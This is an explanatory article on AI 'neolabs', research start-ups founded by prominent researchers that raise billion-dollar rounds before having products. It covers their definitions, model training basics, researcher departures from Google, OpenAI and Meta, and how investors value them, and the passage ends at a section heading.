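# AI neolabs: research companies that raise large sums before they have products

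## What is an AI neolab?

A neolab is a young, independent artificial intelligence (AI) company that puts research breakthroughs ahead of early products and revenue. Well-known researchers start most of them, usually after leaving OpenAI, Google, Meta or a university, and investors have given several of them more than a billion dollars before they had anything to sell. The word was still new in January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal introduced it as a name that "some" people used, and by October general newspapers were explaining it to their readers.

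Two of those explanations came out on 22 October 2026. In *Neolabs*, an article for the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, Jorge Velázquez described a new generation of companies that put scientific research and building AI models first, and that attract venture capital funds and big technology companies although they have no products yet. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), in India's Business Standard, described much the same companies but added that they share a research interest in building ever more capable systems that stay safe and follow human intentions. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

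Business Standard's own examples only partly support that. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, says safe superintelligence is its only goal. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, instead wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and it already offers a tool for customising models. Business Standard also cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years. Fewer than 35 per cent of them (at most ten) had released a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Whether a company with a commercial offering still counts as a neolab depends on the definition used.

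### Who counts

Kate Clark's Wall Street Journal article did much to spread the term. The article, reposted by JL (2026) in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*, defines neolabs as companies that put long-term research and new AI models ahead of immediate profits. Its headline, which McIntyre (2026) gives in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* as "These Billion-Dollar AI Startups Have No Products, No Revenue, and Eager Investors", is stricter. Thinking Machines has a tool on the market, so it doesn't fit the headline, but it can still meet Clark's definition. Reflection AI, which Clark lists and which is building an open-source model, can also meet the definition, whether or not it earns anything from the model.

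*The Rise of NeoLabs*, by Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at the AI-focused venture capital firm Radical Ventures, defines a neolab as a start-up that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs and whose founders are typically scientists and engineers from leading AI companies or universities. Revenue isn't part of the definition, but in practice a company's founding date and business plan affect whether they count it as a neolab. Cohere's founders fit the definition, and include a co-author of Google's original paper on the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). But the company started in 2019 and set out early to sell a platform to businesses, and the two partners treat it as a forerunner. They also list 13 model companies in North America and Europe, excluding frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose models are among the strongest in the world),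 that have raised a billion dollars or more in a single round since the start of 2025, and they classify only eight of these as neolabs.

Leonis Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, uses the broadest definition. Founder Park's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the firm's report, describes a neolab as a company organised around a technical hypothesis. It gathers people, computing power and money first, trains its own models, and treats any product as a by-product of the research. This definition excludes the thousands of start-ups that build applications on other companies' models, but includes robotics companies and laboratories that apply AI to science. Leonis counts 119 neolabs since 2024, most of them without revenue, while Radical Ventures counts "40+" and The Economist 29. Investors can also use the word for quite narrow specialists. *the ai neolab wild west*, an essay from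 the venture firm NEA, discusses Prior Labs, whose models work on tables of data and which the software company SAP agreed to acquire in May 2026.

A total for "the neolabs" therefore means little unless the reader knows who defined the category, and the people defining it often have money at stake. Radical Ventures owns shares in several of the companies it uses as examples, including World Labs and Decart, and its report ends by inviting neolab founders to contact it. Leonis raised $25 million in 2025 for a fund meant to help find the next OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). These interests don't make their counts wrong, but they give both firms a reason to like a large and growing category. Clark, who had no such stake, wrote only that researchers and investors generally put the number in the dozens.

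### How a language model is made

Most neolabs propose to change some step in making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, start out random.

The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Engineers collect a huge body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program adjusts all the weights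 slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of geography because they help with the prediction, without anyone programming them in.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question, so in the second stage developers train it on examples of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task and gets a score from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They normally freeze the weights when the model is in use, and it writes its replies one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it.

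All of this takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a pretraining run at about

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand data-centre chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in about two and a half weeks. If both the model size and the number of tokens doubled, the same chips would need about ten weeks.

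Companies pay for runs like that because models improve predictably with scale. As parameters, data and compute grow together, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, so a developer can use small runs to estimate how well a large one will do. Radical Ventures credits OpenAI with betting on scaling before it was proven, based on Sutskever's intuition that large enough networks with enough data would gain abilities that smaller, cleverer designs could not.

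Many neolabs doubt some part of the established recipe for building AI models. Flapping Airplanes, which Stanford doctoral student Ben Spector started with two co-founders, wants to train models on much less data. Core Automation and Adaption Labs object to freezing a model's weights after training. Inception's models use diffusion instead of writing one token after another. They draft a whole block of text as noise and clean it up over several passes, which should make replies much faster. Other labs think text is the wrong material to train on. All of these labs have trouble forecasting their results, because the known scaling curves describe the established recipe. They have no such curve to show an investor who asks what the next hundred million dollars will buy.

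### Seed rounds and valuations

The investor is usually a venture capital firm, which collects money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, buys shares in young companies, and hopes to sell them years later for many times the price. These firms expect most of their investments to disappoint and a very few to earn enough to cover the rest. Radical Ventures applies this reasoning to neolabs, arguing that most will not reach the frontier but that one that does could justify a whole portfolio.

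A start-up's first substantial sale of shares is its seed round, and later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Seed rounds for ordinary software companies are small, because a few million dollars can be enough to find out whether customers want the product. Neolabs also call their first rounds seed rounds, but they raise far more. On 2 December 2026 Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, announced that Discovery Loop, a new company that aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering, had raised a seed round of $1.2 billion. *80亿！前谷歌首席科学家拿新融资，Hinton、李飞飞都押注了* (智东西, 2026) lists Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors and Google's parent, Alphabet, among the others. *投资人都在找Jeff* (投中网, 2026) notes that the company was 119 days old, with 43 staff and no public product. The round came to about $28 million per employee.

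A valuation is a price for the whole company, worked out from the price of the slice that investors bought. Take Ineffable Intelligence, the London start-up of the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, reports that investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion before their money arrived:

$4.0 billion + $1.1 billion = $5.1 billion.

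The result is the post-money valuation, which is the figure usually reported in headlines. The new investors got 1.1/5.1 of the company, or a little under 22 per cent. The company has $1.1 billion of new cash to spend, and the other $4 billion reflects an opinion about its future. Nobody has offered to buy the whole company for $5.1 billion, and the price can change quickly. Weeks earlier, Ineffable had sold a much smaller batch of shares at a small fraction of that price.

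### What a laboratory must show before it gets more money

All research organisations need more money sooner or later, and they differ in what they have to produce first.

| Organisation | Who pays | What brings the next money |
|---|---|---|
| Software start-up | Venture capital, then customers | Users and revenue, often within months |
| University group | Mostly public and charitable grants | A proposal that other scientists rate highly, and papers from the last grant |
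| Frontier lab | Customers, investors, cloud and chip companies | Large and growing sales, and models that keep up with rivals |
| Neolab | Venture capital and chip companies | A research idea, a team, and other investors' interest |

According to Clark, the most ambitious AI research used to happen in universities or in corporate arms such as Google's DeepMind, while start-ups looked for ways to make money from the results. A neolab pursues the kind of questions university researchers do, but with start-up funding. Spector raised $180 million in January 2026 without a conventional pitch deck, an idea for a hit product or any near-term plan to earn money. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor, raised $50 million for Inception. Very few university groups will ever receive a grant of that size, and a grant committee would have wanted a detailed plan of work. Sutskever has told listeners only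 that he wants to investigate some ideas he finds promising.

Neolabs resemble biotechnology companies more than software companies. A company developing a new drug also spends for years before it earns anything, a comparison Leonis makes at length in the report that Founder Park translated. But drug companies pass through fixed stages of laboratory and animal work, three phases of clinical trials, and approval. The company names a measure of success for each stage in advance, a regulator oversees the process, and investors revalue the company after each result. Neolabs have no equivalent process, and between funding rounds outsiders may see a demonstration, a few papers, a famous new recruit, or nothing.

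In return, success could pay off much faster than it does with a new drug. Leonis argues that a real advance in an AI model can reach paying customers within months, because the company can sell it online as software without building a factory. Venture investors had largely given up on slow, expensive science in the 2010s, and in Leonis's account AI models brought them back because the research was still risky but its results could be sold almost as quickly as software. The argument is sound, but it only covers what happens after a breakthrough. Neolab investors are funding the time before one, when they have little to judge by except the people. Dave Munichiello of GV, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, told Clark that investors now try to find out whether founders are committed for ten years or have four houses to pay for.

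### The precedents

Venture-backed AI labs go back at least to DeepMind, although the investor Pete Sonsini calls them "a new thing" in the article that JL reposted. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. They had no product, and venture capital firms, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, paid for the early work. Google bought the company in 2014 and has funded it ever since. There are now more such labs, and they raise larger sums.

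OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group whose founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and Elon Musk. It explored several directions for a few years before committing to scaling language models. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm because donations could not cover the compute, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to set up Anthropic, which shared OpenAI's faith in scaling but was more vocal about its commitment to safety. Radical Ventures puts the revenue of such companies in the tens of billions of dollars a year and calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs". Investors cite them when a founder has to answer whether a new team can reach the frontier.

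They do settle that question, but they are much weaker evidence about the odds of success, since nobody cites the laboratories that failed. Neither company is a close match for a typical neolab of 2026. Anthropic's founders had already worked on GPT-3, so they left OpenAI with a method they knew worked and needed money mainly to scale it up. A laboratory that wants to replace that method is more like OpenAI in 2015, but OpenAI had donors, several years to change direction, and no billion-dollar valuation to live up to. Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital expects the "vast majority" of neolabs never to cross the technical gap they face, and thinks a model only slightly better than the alternatives will not matter.

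DeepMind may be the more useful precedent. In Kotite and Rosenberg's middle scenario for neolab investors, a larger company absorbs the team and its technology, roughly as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. They caution that most of the giant cloud companies already have a partner, so there are few likely buyers and the number is shrinking.

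## Why are leading researchers leaving large AI companies?

Between May 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic lost well-known researchers to neolabs and similar start-ups, most of which the researchers founded themselves. The table lists the main departures by the month the departure or the new company became public.

| When | Who | Previous role | New company |
|---|---|---|---|
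| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab |
| November 2025 | Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs |
| December 2025 | Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini | Researchers, formerly at Google and Anthropic | Ricursive Intelligence |
| January 2026 | Jerry Tworek | Vice president of research, OpenAI | Core Automation |
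| January 2026 | David Silver | Head of reinforcement learning, Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence |
| Early 2026 | Tim Rocktäschel | Research leader, Google DeepMind | Recursive Superintelligence |
| Early 2026 | Behnam Neyshabur | Researcher, Anthropic | Mirendil |
| July 2026 | Miles Wang | Researcher, OpenAI | A drug-discovery company, then without a name |
| August 2026 | Kevin Weil | Former chief product officer, OpenAI | An AI science start-up |
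| August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | Chief scientist and senior researchers, Google | Discovery Loop |
| September 2026 | Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt, Junhyuk Oh | Research staff, Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence |

More than half of these people came from Google. On 5 August 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Dean and Ghemawat were leaving to start a company. The company's website went live the same day and also named Le and Vinyals as founders. Dean and Vinyals were the two technical leads of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Google therefore lost both on the day it announced who would build the next version. A month later Silver's company, already ten months old, named six recruits "cofounders". Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds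 six 'cofounders'* that four of them had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

Other researchers left Google for large rivals rather than neolabs. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, another Gemini leader, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. The reasons people leave Google therefore only partly explain why they start neolabs.

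The evidence on how many people are moving is mostly anecdotal. Reporters cover these departures because the people are famous, and they seldom mention how many colleagues stayed, so the list above can't show the rate of departure or whether it is rising. The numbers are probably small. If each of the 29 neolabs in The Economist's count had five founders, that would be 145 people over two years, while the large AI companies employ thousands. But a few people can matter a lot. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) explains that the most sought-after researchers can tell which ideas are worth trying and have managed very large experiments, and that they can persuade other scientists to join them. For example, Vinyals joined Google in 2013 after a short email exchange with Dean, and left in 2026 because Dean recruited him again.

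### Disagreement over research direction

LeCun is the clearest case of a researcher who thought the company was working on the wrong thing. He believes that large language models can't lead to superintelligence because they learn from text, and he wants to build models that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. He had led Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, for 12 years. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The reorganisation put LeCun under Wang, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta then cut 600 jobs in the division, including some senior FAIR directors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

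In a November post quoted by Channels TV (2025), LeCun said he was leaving Meta to continue a research programme he had pursued "over the last several years". In a later interview quoted in *'Lost confidence'*, he said that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would like him "to not tell the world that LLMs basically are a dead end". He denied that Wang had given him orders, but added, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do" (Futurism).

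By LeCun's own account, he had worked on the programme at Meta for several years. Meta had tolerated the disagreement for that long, so it alone can't explain why he left in 2025. His influence shrank that year. Insiders told The Decoder that LeCun had considered leaving by the middle of 2025, after the restructuring weakened his team, and that political differences with Mark Zuckerberg made matters worse. LeCun insisted that he was not breaking with Meta, which planned to work with the new company.

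Tworek's departure looks similar, though the account of it relies partly on anonymous sources. He had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He told colleagues that he wanted to try kinds of research that are "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, against Tworek in a dispute over research direction, according to a summary in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

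Nobody has reported a quarrel of that kind in Silver's case. He told friends that he wanted to recover the "awe and wonder" of working on the field's hardest problems, according to a source in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). He had argued in public that language models can't go beyond what humans already know, and DeepMind's main product is a language model, so it is reasonable to guess that he disagreed with the company's direction. But he had been on sabbatical for months before he left, and DeepMind thanked him warmly.

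### Products, publishing and control

In the Core Memory podcast interview *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, Tworek gives the fullest account of how commercial pressure crowds out exploratory research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* sets out his argument. He argues that a company with a popular chatbot must always look strong, or it loses users and can't justify what it spends on chips. It divides its researchers into teams with fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to pursue an idea that spans several teams. The researchers earn so much that they don't want to risk their jobs on something that may fail. In his view, all the big laboratories therefore refine the same design, and most users can't tell the best models apart.

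Likomanova, who is in charge of talent at the investment firm Radical Ventures, similarly argues in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that OpenAI operated much like a neolab between 2018 and 2022, until ChatGPT turned it into a product company. On this view, neolab founders are trying to recreate a kind of workplace that existed a few years ago.

Google DeepMind staff have complained about product work too. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites one engineer who reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time, while Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates. Others were upset that DeepMind was losing its independence from the rest of Google, which Google denies. Yet some of the most prominent people who left went to OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressure to release products is at least as great. Anthropic released two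 significant updates and a new class of model in about four months, during which Google released no frontier model for general use. Part of the frustration at Google was evidently about falling behind competitors, and researchers who want to be ahead have little reason to join a lab that may not release anything for years.

Dean's departure also doesn't fit well with the complaint about products. He told graduates in June 2026 that he had joined Google in 1999 because he "got the itch to join a startup", and Pichai wrote that Dean now wanted to try something new. GeekWire reported that the idea for Discovery Loop was only weeks old when the founders announced it. *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026) quotes their joint statement, which is about speeding up scientific discovery and doesn't criticize Google.

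Limits on publishing seem to have mattered mainly at Meta, which tightened its controls on research papers in 2025. The Decoder reported that FAIR's researchers saw this as a restriction on academic freedom. MIT Technology Review noted that LeCun firmly supports open-source AI and criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for keeping their work closed. But publishing limits are a weak explanation for neolabs in general, because many neolabs publish little themselves and someone who mainly wanted to publish would do better at a university.

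The desire for control explains more of the departures. Murati said on leaving OpenAI that she wanted time and space for her own exploration. LeCun wanted the freedom to do research that he once had at Meta, so he chose to be executive chairman of AMI Labs and let someone else run it. "I can't be a CEO," he told the Financial Times in the interview reprinted as *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. The founders of Discovery Loop have kept much of what they had at Google, which is a founding investor and will supply their computing power for at least the first year. But they now have their own company, with Dean as chief executive.

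Goldie and Mirhoseini had a commercial reason to want independence. Their company builds AI that designs chips, and they realised that chip manufacturers would trust a neutral partner more readily than a competitor such as Google, according to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026).

### Money

To attract and keep AI researchers, Meta and its rivals have offered packages worth more than $100 million. Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple in 2025 with a package that press reports put at about $200 million, and he left for OpenAI after seven months. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google has given some DeepMind researchers a special class of stock options that vest (become the employee's own) faster than usual, to stop Meta from luring them away. One of Nolan's engineers also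 described large retention bonuses. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, in a deal that brought him back to Google, but he left again within two years.

These offers make it hard to believe that the founders of neolabs left because they were short of money. But they don't show that founding a neolab is a financial sacrifice. At Ineffable's valuation of $5.1 billion, a stake of just under 4 per cent is worth as much on paper as Pang's entire package:

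$200 million ÷ $5,100 million ≈ 3.9 per cent.

After the seed round, Silver, the staff and earlier backers still held about 78 per cent of the company. A researcher who expects a new laboratory to succeed therefore has a strong financial reason to start it, whatever Google offers. But a founder can't easily sell that stake, and it may end up worth nothing, while a Google researcher can sell vested shares on any trading day.

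Investors also seek out founders. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024 so that the firm would be ready if he ever left DeepMind. Nearly two years later, Flying Fish made the first investment in his company, and Gorham has since joined the company. The entrepreneur Geordie Rose, a friend of Silver's, registered the company in November 2025, two months before Silver became a director. Silver would have known that money was available, though this doesn't mean that he left for it.

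Less famous people can now raise large amounts too. Wang joined OpenAI from Harvard in March 2024. By July 2026 he was in talks to raise about $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to TechCrunch's sources, and several OpenAI colleagues planned to go with him. Wang disputed the figures and the description of his company but did not offer alternatives (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). A month later, Weil was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million, according to Sunil (2026, *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*).

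Money may explain moves between large companies better than moves to neolabs. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market in 2026, and people who joined beforehand could hope for a large gain. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," a DeepMind employee told Nolan. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that this was his reason because Jumper seemed more interested in science. Neither Jumper nor Shazeer had given a public explanation.

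Tworek thinks high pay makes researchers cautious because they have so much to lose. OpenAI reportedly dropped a rule that made new employees hold their shares for a period, and The Decoder suggested that this might encourage staff to take more risks in their research. The change might also make it easier for them to leave.

### Safety

Some researchers leave over safety rather than to do different research, but most of them have not founded neolabs. Sutskever is the important exception. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, he was one of the board members who tried to remove Altman in November 2023, in a fight that grew out of disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release powerful models. A month after leaving OpenAI, he started a company with "safe" in its name. Yet he said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial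 AI. Departing executives are often polite, so the message isn't strong evidence that he left for other reasons, but it means the case that he left over safety depends on the timing and on what he did next.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, resigned the same week and was much more direct, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, another frontier lab.

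More people resigned over safety in 2026. Alex Turner left DeepMind's safety team in June because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Several other Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the same deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). They objected to what the military might do with AI, which is a separate worry from humans losing control of it.

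In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team at OpenAI, had left OpenAI too. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this was no longer good enough. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). On 8 October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose own organisation, LawZero, is a non-profit, published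 an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

The coverage of Turner, Coxon and Robinson doesn't mention any of them founding or joining a neolab. That isn't surprising, at least for Robinson, who thinks the industry is moving too fast, whereas most neolab founders complain that the large companies are too slow to try new ideas. Some founders are also working on what safety researchers fear. Recursive Superintelligence aims to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and Discovery Loop is interested in it too. Likomanova lists the split between speed and safety as one cause of the neolab boom, but adds that founders can use their independence to prioritize either one.

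### Universities and ordinary start-ups

Students at Stanford, MIT and similar universities increasingly leave during their doctorates, or as soon as they finish, to found their own labs. Ben Spector of Flapping Airplanes is the best-known example. Many academics say they have never seen people leave so quickly, but the evidence for this trend is again anecdotal. A proper measure would compare how many students leave machine learning doctorates now with how many did before 2024. It would also separate those who found companies from those who take jobs at OpenAI or Google, which were hiring students long before neolabs existed.

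Senior academics can sometimes keep their university posts while running a company. Silver is still a professor at University College London while he runs Ineffable, so the university keeps its affiliation with him and perhaps some of his teaching. Doctoral students who leave can't split their work this way, and many of the next generation of professors would have come from the students leaving now.

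Ordinary AI start-ups, which build products on existing models, also have trouble hiring. Likomanova says they can't match the pay or computing power of the large companies, or offer researchers the freedom from customers that a neolab can. A talented engineer who once chose between Google and a small start-up can now also choose a neolab with a billion dollars and no product deadline. Likomanova offers no figures for this, and Radical Ventures invests in both neolabs and the start-ups that compete with them for staff. The explanation is still plausible, because a neolab that has just raised hundreds of millions of dollars can pay salaries for years before it needs a customer. Likomanova reports that this cash reassures some candidates, while others think a company with a very high valuation and no product is a riskier place to work.

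## How do investors price a laboratory with no revenue?

Venture capital firms disagree about how much money neolabs have raised. Leonis Capital counts $94.3 billion raised by 119 laboratories since 2024, in a report that Founder Park translated in September 2026. Radical Ventures puts the total at $40 billion for "40+" laboratories. Only 16 of the 119 companies in the Leonis data have disclosed any revenue, so investors had to price the other 103 without public sales figures.

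### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap comes from how many companies each firm counts. The Leonis figures average about $790 million per laboratory. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) gives $23 billion for 29 neolabs founded since June 2024, which is also about $790 million each, and Radical's rounded figures give about $1 billion each. The average is therefore similar in all three counts, and the total grows as the definition widens. Leonis's broad definition includes self-directing defence systems as well as robotics and science companies, and it covers China as well as the United States and Europe. It also includes companies older than the neolab boom, such as the French model developer Mistral. Radical's figure for laboratories that pursue general intelligence is only $15 billion.

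Timing explains some of the rest. Kotite and Rosenberg announced their $40 billion total in *Radical Reads* in June, three months before the Leonis translation appeared. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, and that neolabs raised nearly five times as much, or about $26 billion, in two quarters. They add that financing was doubling every two quarters. At that rate, the next quarter would have added roughly $22 billion, less than half of the $54 billion gap.

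*The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the venture firm NEA, values all private AI research laboratories at $1.68 trillion. That is the sum of their valuations, which is far more than the cash they have received. General-purpose laboratories account for 93.6 per cent of the total, almost all of it from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI). All other laboratories together are valued at about $108 billion. AI Will, an account on X, passed on a list of 63 neolabs from May 2026, but the list defines neolabs as companies "usually" worth $1 billion or more, so it selects them partly by valuation.

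All three venture firms have a stake in the argument. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) confirms that Radical co-led Discovery Loop's seed round. Radical also owns shares in Ricursive Intelligence and Periodic Labs, so it gains on paper whenever later investors pay more for such companies. Leonis, whose $25 million fund is far too small to lead a round like Discovery Loop's, concludes in its report that smaller, cheaper laboratories suit venture investors best. NEA recommends specialists in its essay and backs some itself, including the materials laboratory CuspAI.

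### What investors have paid

Until a round closes and somebody pays, a reported price is only what somebody hoped for, and the talks can still collapse or end at another price. The Information reported talks at Mirendil, which former Anthropic researchers founded. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* relayed another report from The Information, about Core Automation. A dash in the table means the source gives no figure.

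| Laboratory | Founders came from | Amount | Valuation | Status and date | Product then? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | OpenAI | $1 billion | $32 billion less than a year later | Closed, 2024 | No | Radical Ventures |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion | $12 billion | Closed, 2025 | No | Founder Park |
| AMI Labs | Meta | At least $1 billion | – | Closed by June 2026 | No | Radical Ventures |
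| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Closed by June 2026 | No | 虎嗅网 |
| Flapping Airplanes (seed) | Stanford | $180 million | $1.5 billion | Closed, January 2026 | No | Rojas |
| Flapping Airplanes (Series A) | Stanford | $1 billion | $6 billion | Closed, October 2026 | No | Rojas, citing Bloomberg |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Closed, December 2026 | No | Dean |
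| Mirendil | Anthropic | $175 million | $1 billion | Talks, early 2026 | No | The Information |
| Core Automation | OpenAI | $500 million to $1 billion | – | Talks, early 2026 | No | The Decoder |
| Miles Wang's company | OpenAI | About $200 million | $2 billion | Talks, July 2026 (Wang disputes the figures) | No | TechCrunch's sources |
| Kevin Weil's company | OpenAI | – | At least $750 million | Talks, August 2026 | No | Sunil |

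In September, Founder Park reported that Discovery Loop planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. The company then raised $1.2 billion but did not disclose a valuation, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). The $10 billion figure will probably appear in lists of valuations, although it is still only a planned valuation.

### How the price goes up

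Investors start with the founders. According to the Leonis report that Founder Park translated, the scarce resource is the small group of people, probably a few thousand worldwide, who can credibly lead a training run close to the frontier. Money can buy chips, but it can't quickly produce another such person. Investors therefore treat a founder's record as evidence about the company. This is reasonable, because someone who has led the training of a frontier model is less likely to waste $100 million of computing time than someone who hasn't. But founders built that record using the established method, and most neolabs are raising money to try a different one.

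Founders without that record need a persuasive idea. *Better Wings*, which explains why Alphabet's venture arm, GV, invested in Flapping Airplanes, praises teams willing to challenge a field's basic assumptions. It argues that the next major advance will come from a new approach, not a bigger cluster of chips.

A high valuation also helps a neolab hire. Leonis calls it recruiting infrastructure, because a neolab has to compete with retention offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If a neolab valued at $6 billion offers a researcher $20 million in shares, it gives up a third of one per cent of its stock. At a valuation of $100 million, it would give up a fifth. Hiring a famous researcher then gives the next investor a reason to pay more. Dean devoted much of the announcement of Discovery Loop's funding round to the team, which includes three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing,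 and to the thousands of people who applied within a day of the launch.

Investors then compete for a limited number of shares. Dean described the round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company wanted. Venture firms have good reason to fear missing a deal. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) describes a ranking built from 230,000 investments over 30 years, in which 5 per cent of venture capitalists made about 90 per cent of the industry's profits. A firm can recover from losing $100 million on a failed laboratory, but it may never get another chance like the next Anthropic if it turns that deal down.

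Competition among investors tends to push the price too high, because the bidder with the most optimistic estimate of an uncertain value usually wins. Economists call this the winner's curse. Some bidders also want more than a financial return. Nvidia holds shares in 34 of Leonis's 119 laboratories, more than any venture firm, and sells the chips they need, so it can sensibly pay a price that would be too high for a pension fund.

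Finally, the last price becomes the starting point for the next one. Flapping Airplanes went from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months, and Rojas reports that it still had no product, no revenue and only a couple of dozen people. If both figures are post-money, the older shares were worth $5 billion just before the second round's cash came in, so each rose about 3.3-fold:

($6.0 billion − $1.0 billion) ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 3.3.

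Index Ventures, which had joined the company's initial funding, led the new round with Lux Capital. Existing investors know the research better than outsiders, so their willingness to buy more is informative. But they also benefit when their existing shares rise in price.

Investors sometimes refuse a laboratory's asking price. In late 2025 Thinking Machines reportedly sought money at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous $12 billion, and the round never closed. The Leonis report attributes the difference between the two valuations more to investors' mood than to any public change in the research. The failed round is evidence that valuations don't rise automatically, although $12 billion was already high for a company that had no product when it raised the money.

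Companies with very different revenues can have the same valuation. Founder Park values both Mistral and the robotics company Skild at $14 billion, although Mistral has annual recurring revenue of about $400 million and Skild has disclosed $30 million. Investors are therefore paying about 35 times revenue for Mistral and 470 times for Skild. By comparison, Joshi and colleagues report that the top tenth of software companies trade at 15 to 18 times the next year's revenue. At 18 times, Skild's $30 million would justify a price of $540 million, or about 4 per cent of its valuation. Skild's revenue may well grow quickly, but nearly all of its valuation still depends on technology that customers have yet to buy.

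### Why biotechnology is easier to price

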